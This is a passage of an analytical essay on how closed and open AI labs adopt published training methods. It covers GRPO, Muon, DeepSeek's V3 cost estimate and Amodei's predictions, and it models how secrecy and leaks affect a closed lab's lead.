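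DualPipe built on public work. The idea of splitting the backward pass in two came from ZeroBubble, a 2023 method from the Singapore company Sea. Chimera, a 2021 schedule, had already fed a pipeline from both ends. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that ZeroBubble's developers have since shown that the two-ended design is unnecessary. Cutting the schedule in half removes the need for a second copy of the weights.

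### Group relative policy optimization

Reinforcement learning depends on measuring whether an answer was better or worse than expected. PPO, the method OpenAI published in 2017, does this with a second network, the value model, which predicts the score an answer will receive. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because an answer is normally scored only at the end.

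*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and is right once. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

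| Answer | Reward | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been right, each correct answer would have received only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

The full objective, which training maximises, also limits how far the model can move at once:

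J = average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives answer i, divided by what that probability was when the model wrote the answer. "Clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the correct answer has become 1.5 times as likely, the formula uses only 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so there is no reward for making the answer even more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

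DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers generated for each. The model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. "DeepSeekMath" doesn't measure how much computation GRPO saves. The method removes a large network from training, but generating many answers to each question also takes computation.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a later variant that discards such groups and also drops the drift penalty.

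### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek's cost estimate for V3 multiplies the hours its chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figures are consistent with each other. At 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, DeepSeek needed 2,664,000 GPU-hours to train on 14.8 trillion tokens. On 2,048 chips, that is 1,301 hours, or 54 days.

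DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs. The V3 report's experiments with 8-bit training, the routing bias and the second prediction alone used almost a fifth as much computation as the final run, or slightly less if some of them shared a baseline. This is a rough estimate made by multiplying active weights by tokens. The total also omits salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used an early model from its R1 series to write training examples for V3, and the 5,000 hours for the last stage probably don't include training that model.

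Amodei accepted $6 million as the cost of a single training run but objected to comparing it with US companies' entire budgets. He cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of that total.

### Uptake by Nvidia

Nvidia's software is the clearest evidence that a large company took up these methods. *FP8 Blockwise Scaling*, part of the documentation for Nvidia's training library, describes an 8-bit method "inspired by" the one DeepSeek used for V3. By default, it uses the same number format and the same block sizes, 128 numbers for activations and 128 × 128 for weights. DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of V3 at higher precision, so Nvidia overstates when it calls V3 the first large open model trained "entirely" in 8-bit precision.

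Megatron Core, Nvidia's open-source software for training large models, includes the schedule based on DualPipe and supports multi-token prediction. It can also use DeepEP, DeepSeek's own program for moving tokens between experts. Nvidia's engineers use V3 as a main test case for the software.

A closed lab can therefore get most of DeepSeek's training methods from its chip supplier, as with FlashAttention. But Nvidia mentions only users "across academia and industry", and a lab with its own training software may use none of this. Newer chips make DeepSeek's 8-bit method less relevant. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have built-in support for microscaling, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, and Nvidia recommends that format over DeepSeek's for those chips. A closed lab that trains with microscaling on Blackwell isn't necessarily using anything it learned from DeepSeek.

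### Meta's war rooms

In January 2025 The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. According to the summary of that report in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), two teams were to find out how DeepSeek had made training and running its models cheaper, a third was to work out what data it had used, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Meta's Llama models along DeepSeek's lines. The details came from anonymous employees. Meta said only that it regularly evaluated all competing models.

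Zuckerberg confirmed the general intention a few days later, when he told investors on a call that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (Griffin, 2025, *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts ‘really big year’ in AI*).

Llama 4 followed in April and was Meta's first series of mixture-of-experts models (Jackson, 2025, *Meta Unveils Llama 4 AI Series Featuring New Expert-Based Architecture*). According to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, which also draws on The Information, Meta had debated switching to this design for more than a year, and DeepSeek's results were a turning point. Google had published mixture-of-experts language models years before, so DeepSeek's influence here was mainly to show that the design worked very well.

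Llama 4 is closer to DeepSeek's own work in one detail, its shared expert. Meta's announcement, quoted in Lockwood's *Llama 4*, describes 128 experts for the router to choose from plus a shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek's models also have a shared expert, which DeepSeek names as one of the differences from Google's earlier design. Wolfe, in *Llama 4*, points out that Meta didn't disclose how it balanced the experts, so outsiders can't tell whether it adopted the routing bias.

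Meta still released its best models openly at the time, so this counts as a closed lab using an open lab's work only if Meta carried the methods over to its closed Muse models. Meta hasn't disclosed whether it did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not known to have said they train with DeepSeek's routing bias, DualPipe or GRPO. None of the ten outside components in OpenAI's gpt-oss came from DeepSeek.

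### Amodei's two predictions

In his essay, Amodei praised DeepSeek for its KV cache and for pushing mixture-of-experts models further than before. He predicted that US labs would soon apply such innovations, unless they had already discovered them. This seems to conflict with his prediction in the same essay that US companies would match DeepSeek's low costs, but not "by copying DeepSeek", because they were achieving the usual cost reductions themselves.

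The predictions are compatible if the first is about individual methods and the second is about the total reduction in cost. Suppose DeepSeek's methods together have a compute multiplier of 2, and a US lab already has private equivalents of some of them, with a combined multiplier of 1.6. Adopting the rest gives the lab a further multiplier of 1.25, which is useful, but most of the lab's total reduction came from its own work.

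Yet the "usual" reductions can come from outside a lab. Amodei attributes them to ideas that "the field" keeps producing, and the field includes published research. A US lab could keep pace with the trend partly by reading DeepSeek's papers. Amodei also had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because he heads a competitor and his essay argues that export controls on chips were working.

His claim that V3's cost was "on trend" can be roughly tested. He guessed that training costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of 2, and concluded that a cost 8 times lower would have been normal.

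The eightfold figure is based on a full year between the two models, but Amodei himself puts the gap at 7 to 10 months. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. The actual cost ratio is uncertain because Amodei gave only a rough cost for Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $20–40 million, it cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3.

| Assumptions | How much cheaper V3 should have been |
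|---|---|
| 12 months at 4 a year, V3 worse by a factor of 2 | 8 times |
| 7–10 months at 4 a year, V3 worse by a factor of 2 | 4.5–6.3 times |
| 7–10 months at 4 a year, equal quality | 2.2–3.2 times |
| 7–10 months at 1.68 a year (the 2020 estimate), V3 worse by a factor of 2 | 2.7–3.1 times |

With the corrected dates, V3 was still about on trend, but they don't support Amodei's suggestion that it probably fell short. The result depends heavily on the factor of 2 for quality, which was a guess. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did worse than Sonnet at fixing real software problems (42.0 against 50.8) but much better on 500 mathematics problems (90.2 against 78.3). If the two models were equally good overall, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts, and US labs had more to learn from it than Amodei implied.

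### Why cheaper training doesn't reduce spending

Amodei expected US labs to use DeepSeek's methods in training runs that would still cost billions. His example of the $10 million model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks helps explain why. On the same scale, he puts a $1 million model at 20% and a $100 million model at 60%. If C is the amount spent and m is the compute multiplier of any new technique, these figures fit the formula:

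score = 20 × log₁₀(m × C / $100,000)

Consider a lab that spends $100 million to train a model that scores 60%. If it adopts a technique that halves the cost of reaching a given score, it can either get 60% for $50 million or spend the same $100 million and get 66%. The second $50 million used to raise the score from 54% to 60%, and now raises it from 60% to 66%. The gain is still six points, so a lab that was willing to pay $50 million for six points before has no reason to cut its budget now.

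This explains why spending doesn't fall, but Amodei thinks it rises. For spending to rise, later points have to be worth more than earlier ones. He suggests they are, since another tenfold increase in spending may raise a model's ability from that of an undergraduate to that of someone with a doctorate. Competition and investors' money can also push budgets up.

There is no sign that cheaper training methods led Meta to spend less. Its capital expenditure was $39.2 billion in 2024, and shortly before its war rooms on DeepSeek became public, it planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and its core business in 2025. Zuckerberg told investors that heavy investment in infrastructure would probably remain an advantage, though he thought it was too early to be sure how DeepSeek's success would affect this, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering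 and business*. A year later, Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026. These totals cover far more than training, and Meta would probably have spent heavily without DeepSeek.

In Amodei's example, a technique that makes training 1.25 times as efficient adds about two points to any lab's score, whether the lab spends $6 million or $1 billion. Publishing such a technique would leave the gap between rich and poor labs unchanged. DeepSeek's methods probably favour rich labs somewhat, because they help more with larger models. DualPipe is useful only when a model is spread over many machines, and in Nvidia's tests 8-bit precision sped up training considerably more for the largest Llama model than for the smallest.

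## Absorptive capacity: what it takes to use a published idea

Anyone can read a published technique, but a company needs skilled researchers and computing time to use it. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. The term comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied how companies learn from research done elsewhere.

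In the traditional view, a firm does less research if competitors can exploit the results. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, pointed out that firms also do research in order to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. The more useful outside knowledge there is, the more a firm gains from being able to understand it. In simplified form, the model in *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is:

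firm's knowledge = R + a × (S + U)

The more research a firm does itself (R), the larger the share of outside knowledge it can use (a). Outside knowledge consists of what leaks from competitors (S) and what universities and other outside sources produce (U). Suppose there are 100 units of outside knowledge. A firm with 10 units of its own research that can use 20% of the outside knowledge has 30 units in total. If it doubles its research to 20 units and can then use 35%, it has 55. The extra 10 units of research added 25 units of knowledge, 15 of them from other people's work.

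Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers, using data from the 1970s. They expected firms to spend more on research when the outside knowledge they relied on was hard to use. Knowledge from universities is harder to use than knowledge from equipment suppliers, who tailor their work to a company's needs. As predicted, research spending rose most with the importance of universities as a source, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. The study found correlations and didn't measure absorptive capacity directly.

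FlashAttention fits this ranking, since labs that get it ready-made from Nvidia, their equipment supplier, need little expertise of their own.

### From a paper to a large training run

To use a published technique that changes how a model learns, a lab has to do four things:

1. Read the paper and decide whether the idea is worth trying.
2. Write the technique into its own training software.
3. Test it on models of several sizes against its current method.
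4. Use it in a large run, where a failure could waste months of work.

Reading papers is easy, but choosing which ideas to use is difficult because most proposals fail. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, the mathematician Michael Crawshaw describes a decade of attempts to replace the standard optimizer as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". A lab with no optimizer specialists would struggle to identify the exception. Cohen and Levinthal warned of "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up because it can no longer tell which new results matter.

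The computation needed for testing depends on the size of the models. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with a tenth of the weights needs a tenth of the tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the smaller model takes about 1% as much computation to train.

### How Muon works

Muon, an optimizer published in 2024, is a good test case because it went through all four steps in public. Its main competitor is AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon updates a whole matrix (table) of weights as a unit.

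At each training step, Muon updates a running total of recent gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each weight. If G is the latest gradient and μ is usually 0.95, the total, called the momentum, is:

M′ = μM + G

In practice a few directions usually dominate M, so an update based directly on it would mostly repeat the same kinds of change. Muon replaces M with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix, O, which has equal strength in every direction. It then changes the weights W by a small step of size η:

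W′ = W − ηO

For example, take this momentum matrix:

M = [6, −0.8; 8, 0.6]

The semicolon separates the rows. The first column, (6, 8), has length 10, and the second, (−0.8, 0.6), has length 1. The columns are at right angles, so the nearest orthogonal matrix keeps their directions and gives both a length of 1:

O = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

The second column was ten times weaker than the first and now counts equally.

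Finding O exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates it with Newton–Schulz steps, which need only matrix multiplication. The software first divides M by its overall size, here √101 = 10.05, and then repeats the following step five times:

X′ = 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

In this example each step changes a column's length x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ and leaves its direction alone.

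| After step | Length of first column | Length of second column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The lengths end up almost equal, but at 0.7 instead of 1. When a matrix's columns aren't at right angles, the same steps even out its singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions.

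Muon's inventors chose coefficients that enlarge small values quickly, but using the same ones at every step makes the lengths bounce around 1. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute, a New York research centre, and New York University worked out the best coefficients for each step separately and called the method Polar Express. A simple change shows why this helps. If the fifth step above used 1.5x − 0.5x³ instead, the lengths would end at 0.99 and 0.98. (These are not the actual Polar Express coefficients.)

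### From a speed contest to trillion-weight models

Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100s. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method improved the record by a factor of 1.35. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes in 2026, but many other changes contributed to that 37-fold improvement.

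A weak comparison is less help in winning a contest of this kind than in publishing a paper, because each entry has to beat the best previous one. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead developer, never wrote a formal paper on it and said of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) quotes this remark and describes several later improvements, including a record set with Polar Express. The contest's main weakness is that its model is small, with about 124 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

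Moonshot AI took on the problem of scale. In February 2025 Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens. Some weights kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent them precisely. The size of the updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. In an orthogonal matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical entry is 1/√max(A, B), which is 0.022 for a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 but only 0.011 for one of 2,048 × 8,192. Moonshot fixed both problems with a new update rule:

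W′ = W − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

The square root gives every matrix updates of about the same size, and the factor of 0.2 makes them similar in size to AdamW's. The last term, weight decay, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Srivastava found that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good on the contest's small model. A lab that tested weight decay only at that scale would have rejected it, even though Muon needs it in larger models.

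Moonshot then compared the two optimizers on five model sizes from 399 million to 1.5 billion weights. Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW for the same error, a compute multiplier of 1.9. Moonshot also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, Moonlight, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and a version with AdamW for comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens the scores were:

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
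|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |

Muon did clearly better in programming and competition mathematics but about the same in general knowledge.

Adopting Muon also meant changing the training software. Standard programs save memory by dividing the optimizer's numbers among many chips, which works for AdamW because it treats each weight separately. Muon needs the whole matrix, so Moonshot's engineers wrote and released code to reassemble it. They also said they would soon contribute a version to Nvidia's Megatron-LM. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's scaling as an option alongside Jordan's.

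Three Chinese open labs have used Muon for very large models. PyTorch's blog lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 (1 trillion weights), Zhipu's GLM-5 (744 billion), and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). Moonshot used a modified version, and Zhipu had to adapt Muon to work with multi-head latent attention.

A lab can't get the full benefit of Muon by switching to it on a finished model. When Moonshot fine-tuned Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, Muon did slightly worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on three tests and four points worse on GSM8K. A lab that has trained all its models with AdamW has to pretrain a new one to find out how much Muon would help.

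### Keller Jordan's move to OpenAI

Jordan is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation. Muon was public before Jordan joined, and OpenAI now employs someone who knows it thoroughly. This meets two of the four conditions for adoption, prior publication and an outside source. It doesn't show that OpenAI trains any model with Muon or with an optimizer that is materially the same. OpenAI may have hired Jordan for general ability and assigned other work, or it may use an improved optimizer that nobody outside has seen. The evidence for Triton, whose inventor also joined OpenAI, is much stronger because OpenAI has confirmed in writing that it used Triton for gpt-oss.

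A hire can still make adoption easier. The inventor of a technique probably knows which variants failed and which settings matter, and much of this never appears in a paper. But Cohen and Levinthal argued that hiring can only partly give a company absorptive capacity. New technical staff need time to learn how the company works, and colleagues who understand the field well enough to use their knowledge. OpenAI has many such colleagues, so it could benefit from Jordan's knowledge much sooner than a company that does no optimizer research.

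Open labs could still use Muon after the hire because their engineers already had the code. Noah Amsel, who helped develop Polar Express, says that Microsoft Research and larger "frontier-scale" models use it. The Simons Foundation article doesn't name the models, so they could be open or closed.

### Published gains often disappear in other labs' tests

Google researchers ran the first large test of whether published improvements carry over to another implementation. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) built more than 40 modifications into the same transformer, which had 223 million weights in its basic form. They kept the training settings fixed and tested the resulting models on translation, summarisation, question answering and language understanding. Most modifications did not meaningfully improve performance.

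Programming errors don't seem to be the main explanation. Google's researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. The modifications that helped were mostly small changes, techniques that made the model larger or slower, or techniques that researchers had developed in the same software. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses two of them, RMSNorm and SwiGLU. Testing many ideas on a small model therefore helped identify methods that became standard.

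Five years later the pattern was similar. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent compared 19 newer modifications with a standard model of 1.2 billion weights. They first trained the standard model three times with different random starting points, and its average score on 12 tests varied by 0.4 percentage points. Only two modifications beat it by enough to pass a strict statistical test, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five were clearly worse.

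HybridNorm, one of the two successful modifications, then failed at 3 billion weights, where all three training runs broke down at about the same point. The other, a small change to softmax called Softpick, trained without trouble at both sizes.

Tencent's researchers didn't tune the settings for each technique, so some techniques may have failed because the settings didn't suit them. AttnRes, a method from Moonshot, scored 6.1 points below the standard model in their tests but might do much better with settings chosen for it. A lab that tests many ideas quickly will reject some good ones.

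A weak comparison can make a new optimizer look better than it is. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which their inventors had described as twice as fast. The Stanford group tuned each optimizer separately on models with 130, 300 and 520 million weights, changing one setting at a time until the results stopped improving, then used these results to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights. They found that many earlier studies had used the same poor learning rate (step size) for AdamW. Correcting that alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights.

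The group defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given error, divided by the number the new optimizer needs. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative had a speedup above 1.4. The speedup of the best ones, including Muon, fell from 1.3–1.4 on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, AdamW averaged 67.2 on a set of ten tests and Muon averaged 67.0. The fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with 20 tokens per weight, but the group did not train a model that large.

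### Is Muon worth 1.9 or 1.1?

Moonshot's estimate for models of a similar size was 1.9, and tuning may explain part of the difference. For models with about half a billion weights, Wen's group generally found that learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best. Moonshot also searched for good AdamW settings, but used a rate of about 0.0009 at that size. The two groups used different data and batch sizes, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but Moonshot's AdamW may have been slower than it needed to be.

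Moonshot's own results also suggest that the advantage shrinks with scale, though more slowly. Its fitted curves for the error at a computing budget C are:

Muon: 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

AdamW's error falls slightly faster as C grows. By these formulas, each tenfold increase in computation reduces Muon's multiplier by about 8%, so a multiplier of 1.9 would be about 1.5 after a thousandfold increase. Because the exponents are rounded, the true figure could be from 1.3 to 1.7, even if the formulas still hold at that scale.

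The large models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek are good evidence that Muon works at scale and that their engineers thought it worthwhile. They don't show how much computation it saves, because measuring that would require training the same model again with AdamW. If Muon's compute multiplier for a closed lab's model is only 1.1, Jordan's knowledge is worth having but wouldn't change the lab's position much.

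### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers disagree about how much progress has come from techniques that save more computation in larger training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They judged that techniques of this kind had contributed very little. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by removing and restoring individual techniques, and concluded the opposite.

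On small models, the tested changes produced a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Multiplying their individual gains would have given 21.7 times, so their effects overlapped. The same overlap reduces the gain for any lab that adds a published technique to an already efficient system.

Gundlach's group then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 as the models improved, and the researchers extrapolated this trend to the budgets of 2023:

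| Change | Estimated multiplier at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division of computation between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| All other changes included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically so that each doubling counts equally. The other changes, such as SwiGLU and rotary embeddings, helped small and large models by about the same factor.

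The main weakness of this study is that its models were small, with at most 29 million weights. Small errors in the measured trend could greatly change the figure of 352. The sample is also historical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large budgets but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large budgets because companies were increasing theirs. Researchers who expected budgets to stay small might have found other techniques.

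The same paper gives an extreme model of progress that depends on scale. If A is the quality of the available methods and T is the computing budget, capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a lab's results equal the quality of its methods times its budget, and a published technique raises that quality from 10 to 100, but only for labs with large budgets. A university with a budget of 10 stays at 10 × 10 = 100, while a company with a budget of 100 goes from 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Real techniques are rarely this one-sided, but the example shows how a published discovery can benefit only the largest labs.

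Methods like this are also hard to recognise. Gundlach's group points out that a technique could make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a lab without a large budget would probably discard it.

### More tests, but more to lose

Closed labs with large computing budgets can test more outside ideas than a university or a small open lab. Epoch AI reports that most of the computing that AI labs pay for goes to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab with $100 million for experiments could spend half on testing 500 ideas at $100,000 each and half on repeating the best 50 on larger models at $1 million each. A lab with $10 million that split its budget the same way could test 50 ideas and repeat five. If one published idea in 20 is useful, the richer lab can expect to test 25 useful ideas and the poorer lab two or three.

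On the other hand, Epoch AI also argues that rich labs may keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them far more, while poorer labs take risks to save computation. This is only partly convincing, because a success also saves a rich lab more. Suppose a technique with a multiplier of 1.1 would save $9 million on a $100 million run, and a failure would waste $50 million. The technique is worth the risk if the chance of failure is below about 15%. For a $10 million run, both amounts are a tenth as large, so the limit is still 15%. With a multiplier of 1.9, the limit would be 49%.

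A rich lab has more reason to be cautious if it also has a lead to protect. A failed three-month run could erase almost all of a closed lab's lead over the best open model, which could be much more serious than the wasted computing time. Optimizers that save only 10% on larger models, as in the Stanford tests, may not justify even a small risk of such a delay.

When a training run breaks down, as those with HybridNorm did, engineers can stop it immediately and restart from a saved copy with other settings. A model that trains normally but turns out worse is more dangerous. In Tencent's tests, replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the prediction error by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 points. Wen's group also found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, so a good result halfway through doesn't guarantee a good model.

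Closed labs can avoid much of this risk by waiting for someone else to publish a large run. Cohen and Levinthal noted that companies may do basic research so they can be a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance. Moonshot found and fixed Muon's problems at scale, and Zhipu and DeepSeek then showed that it could train even larger models of different designs. A closed lab that had already tested Muon on small models could use these results to skip some intermediate tests. It would still have to check that Muon worked with its own architecture and beat its own optimizer, which may already be better than AdamW.

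## The argument that one-way secrecy gives a lasting advantage

Once Moonshot had published its fixes for Muon, every closed lab could use them. If one of those labs then improved the optimizer further, Moonshot would probably hear nothing about it. The closed lab would have one-way secrecy, meaning that it uses techniques others publish and withholds its own. The argument that this gives closed labs a lasting advantage has four premises:

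1. Closed labs see everything that open labs publish.
2. Closed labs can use it at small cost.
3. Open labs don't see what closed labs find.
4. What closed labs find matters, and adds to what is already public.

If all four are true, closed labs can build on everyone's research, while open labs can build only on the public part. Closed labs would then pull ahead even if their researchers were no more inventive. Their advantage would be structural because it would come from the rules about who can see whose work.

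Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the last two premises in the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, so a few American labs would soon be far ahead of everyone else, including open models. He thought this lead could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, unless the secrets leaked. Yin and Wang (2026) come closer to making the whole argument in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. They find that contestants who can see the best current solution have a "structural advantage" over those who can't, and they apply this to open and closed AI labs.

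### Permanent and delayed secrecy

A simple model shows how much depends on whether closed labs' secrets ever get out. Suppose closed and open labs start level, and each side's own findings double its efficiency every year. Efficiency here means how much a lab gets from a given amount of computation, so each doubling is a compute multiplier of 2. Gains from different findings multiply, and closed labs need three months to put an open lab's findings to use. After t years:

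closed labs' efficiency = 2^t × 2^(t − 0.25)

If nothing leaks from closed labs, open labs have only their own findings and reach 2^t after t years, which is 8 after three years. Closed labs reach 8 × 6.7 = 54 in the same time, a 6.7-fold lead. The 8 comes from their own findings and the 6.7 from open labs' findings.

Now suppose that open labs can use closed labs' findings after six months, whether they get them from a departing employee, a late publication or their own reconstruction:

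open labs' efficiency = 2^t × 2^(t − 0.5)

After three years this comes to 8 × 5.7 = 45, and closed labs lead by a factor of only 1.19.

| Years | Closed labs' lead if nothing leaks | Closed labs' lead if findings leak after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 1.19 |

Each side's own findings are worth a factor of 8 after three years, so they cancel out. Under permanent secrecy, the closed labs' 6.7-fold lead is the value of what they have taken from open labs, and it grows for as long as open labs keep publishing. If closed labs' findings reach open labs after six months, closed labs have half a year of findings that open labs lack, and open labs have a quarter-year of findings that closed labs lack. Neither amount grows, so the lead stays at 2^0.5 / 2^0.25 = 1.19.

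The lead therefore grows if secrecy is permanent, but is capped if findings come out after a delay. The cap is 1.7 for a one-year delay and 3.4 for a two-year delay. If closed findings leak after three months, there is no lead.

The model assumes that both sides are equally inventive, that their pace never changes, that their findings don't overlap, and that every finding leaks after the same time. The last assumption is the least realistic, since a simple idea can spread in one conversation but a large body of engineering can't. If a fifth of closed labs' yearly gain (a factor of 1.15) never leaks and the rest leaks after six months, the lead is 1.7-fold after three years and 4.4-fold after ten. A closed lab's lead can therefore grow without the lab keeping everything secret, but the secrets have to stay useful. Techniques go out of date. For example, by 2026 DeepSeek had already replaced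 the attention design it introduced in 2024.

### What closed labs gain from reading

Open labs hold things back too. They rarely publish their full training data, and their papers seldom list every failed experiment. Closed labs can't read any of this, which gives each open lab some protection, but other open labs can't read it either. OpenAI and Moonshot can both read whatever DeepSeek publishes, but if DeepSeek doesn't explain how it filters its training data, neither can copy the method.

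Using a paper also costs money, because a lab needs staff who can understand and apply outside research, and most published changes fail when another lab tests them. If closed labs could use only half of what open labs find, those findings would improve their efficiency by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 2, and their efficiency lead after three years of permanent secrecy would be a factor of 2.6 instead of 6.7. But open labs have similar costs when they use each other's papers, and they usually have less computing power for the tests. The cost therefore reduces closed labs' advantage only if they find outside ideas harder to use than open labs do.

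Aschenbrenner's chapter raises a more serious difficulty for this argument, although he doesn't present it as one. He writes that "academia is surprisingly irrelevant" because almost all frontier progress in algorithms happens inside the labs. If so, closed labs gain little from reading published work, and could be far ahead only because of their own research. In the model, if open labs discover nothing, closed labs have an eightfold lead after three years of permanent secrecy, whether or not they read published papers. This is an argument for secrecy in general and doesn't depend on the one-way flow of published work.

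Closed labs do use academic work, though. Google runs FlashAttention in a large commercial model, and universities produced four of the ten outside components in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Aschenbrenner was also writing in June 2024, before DeepSeek published V3 and Muon came out, and open companies have since become a much richer source of ideas. Nobody outside the closed labs knows how much they gain from outside techniques, because no closed lab is known to have published how much computation these techniques save in its best model.

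### Leaks through people

Secrets are hard to keep when thousands of people know them. According to Aschenbrenner, leading labs in 2024 did almost no background checks, barely restricted who could see what, and stored material on services that were easy to hack, and their researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

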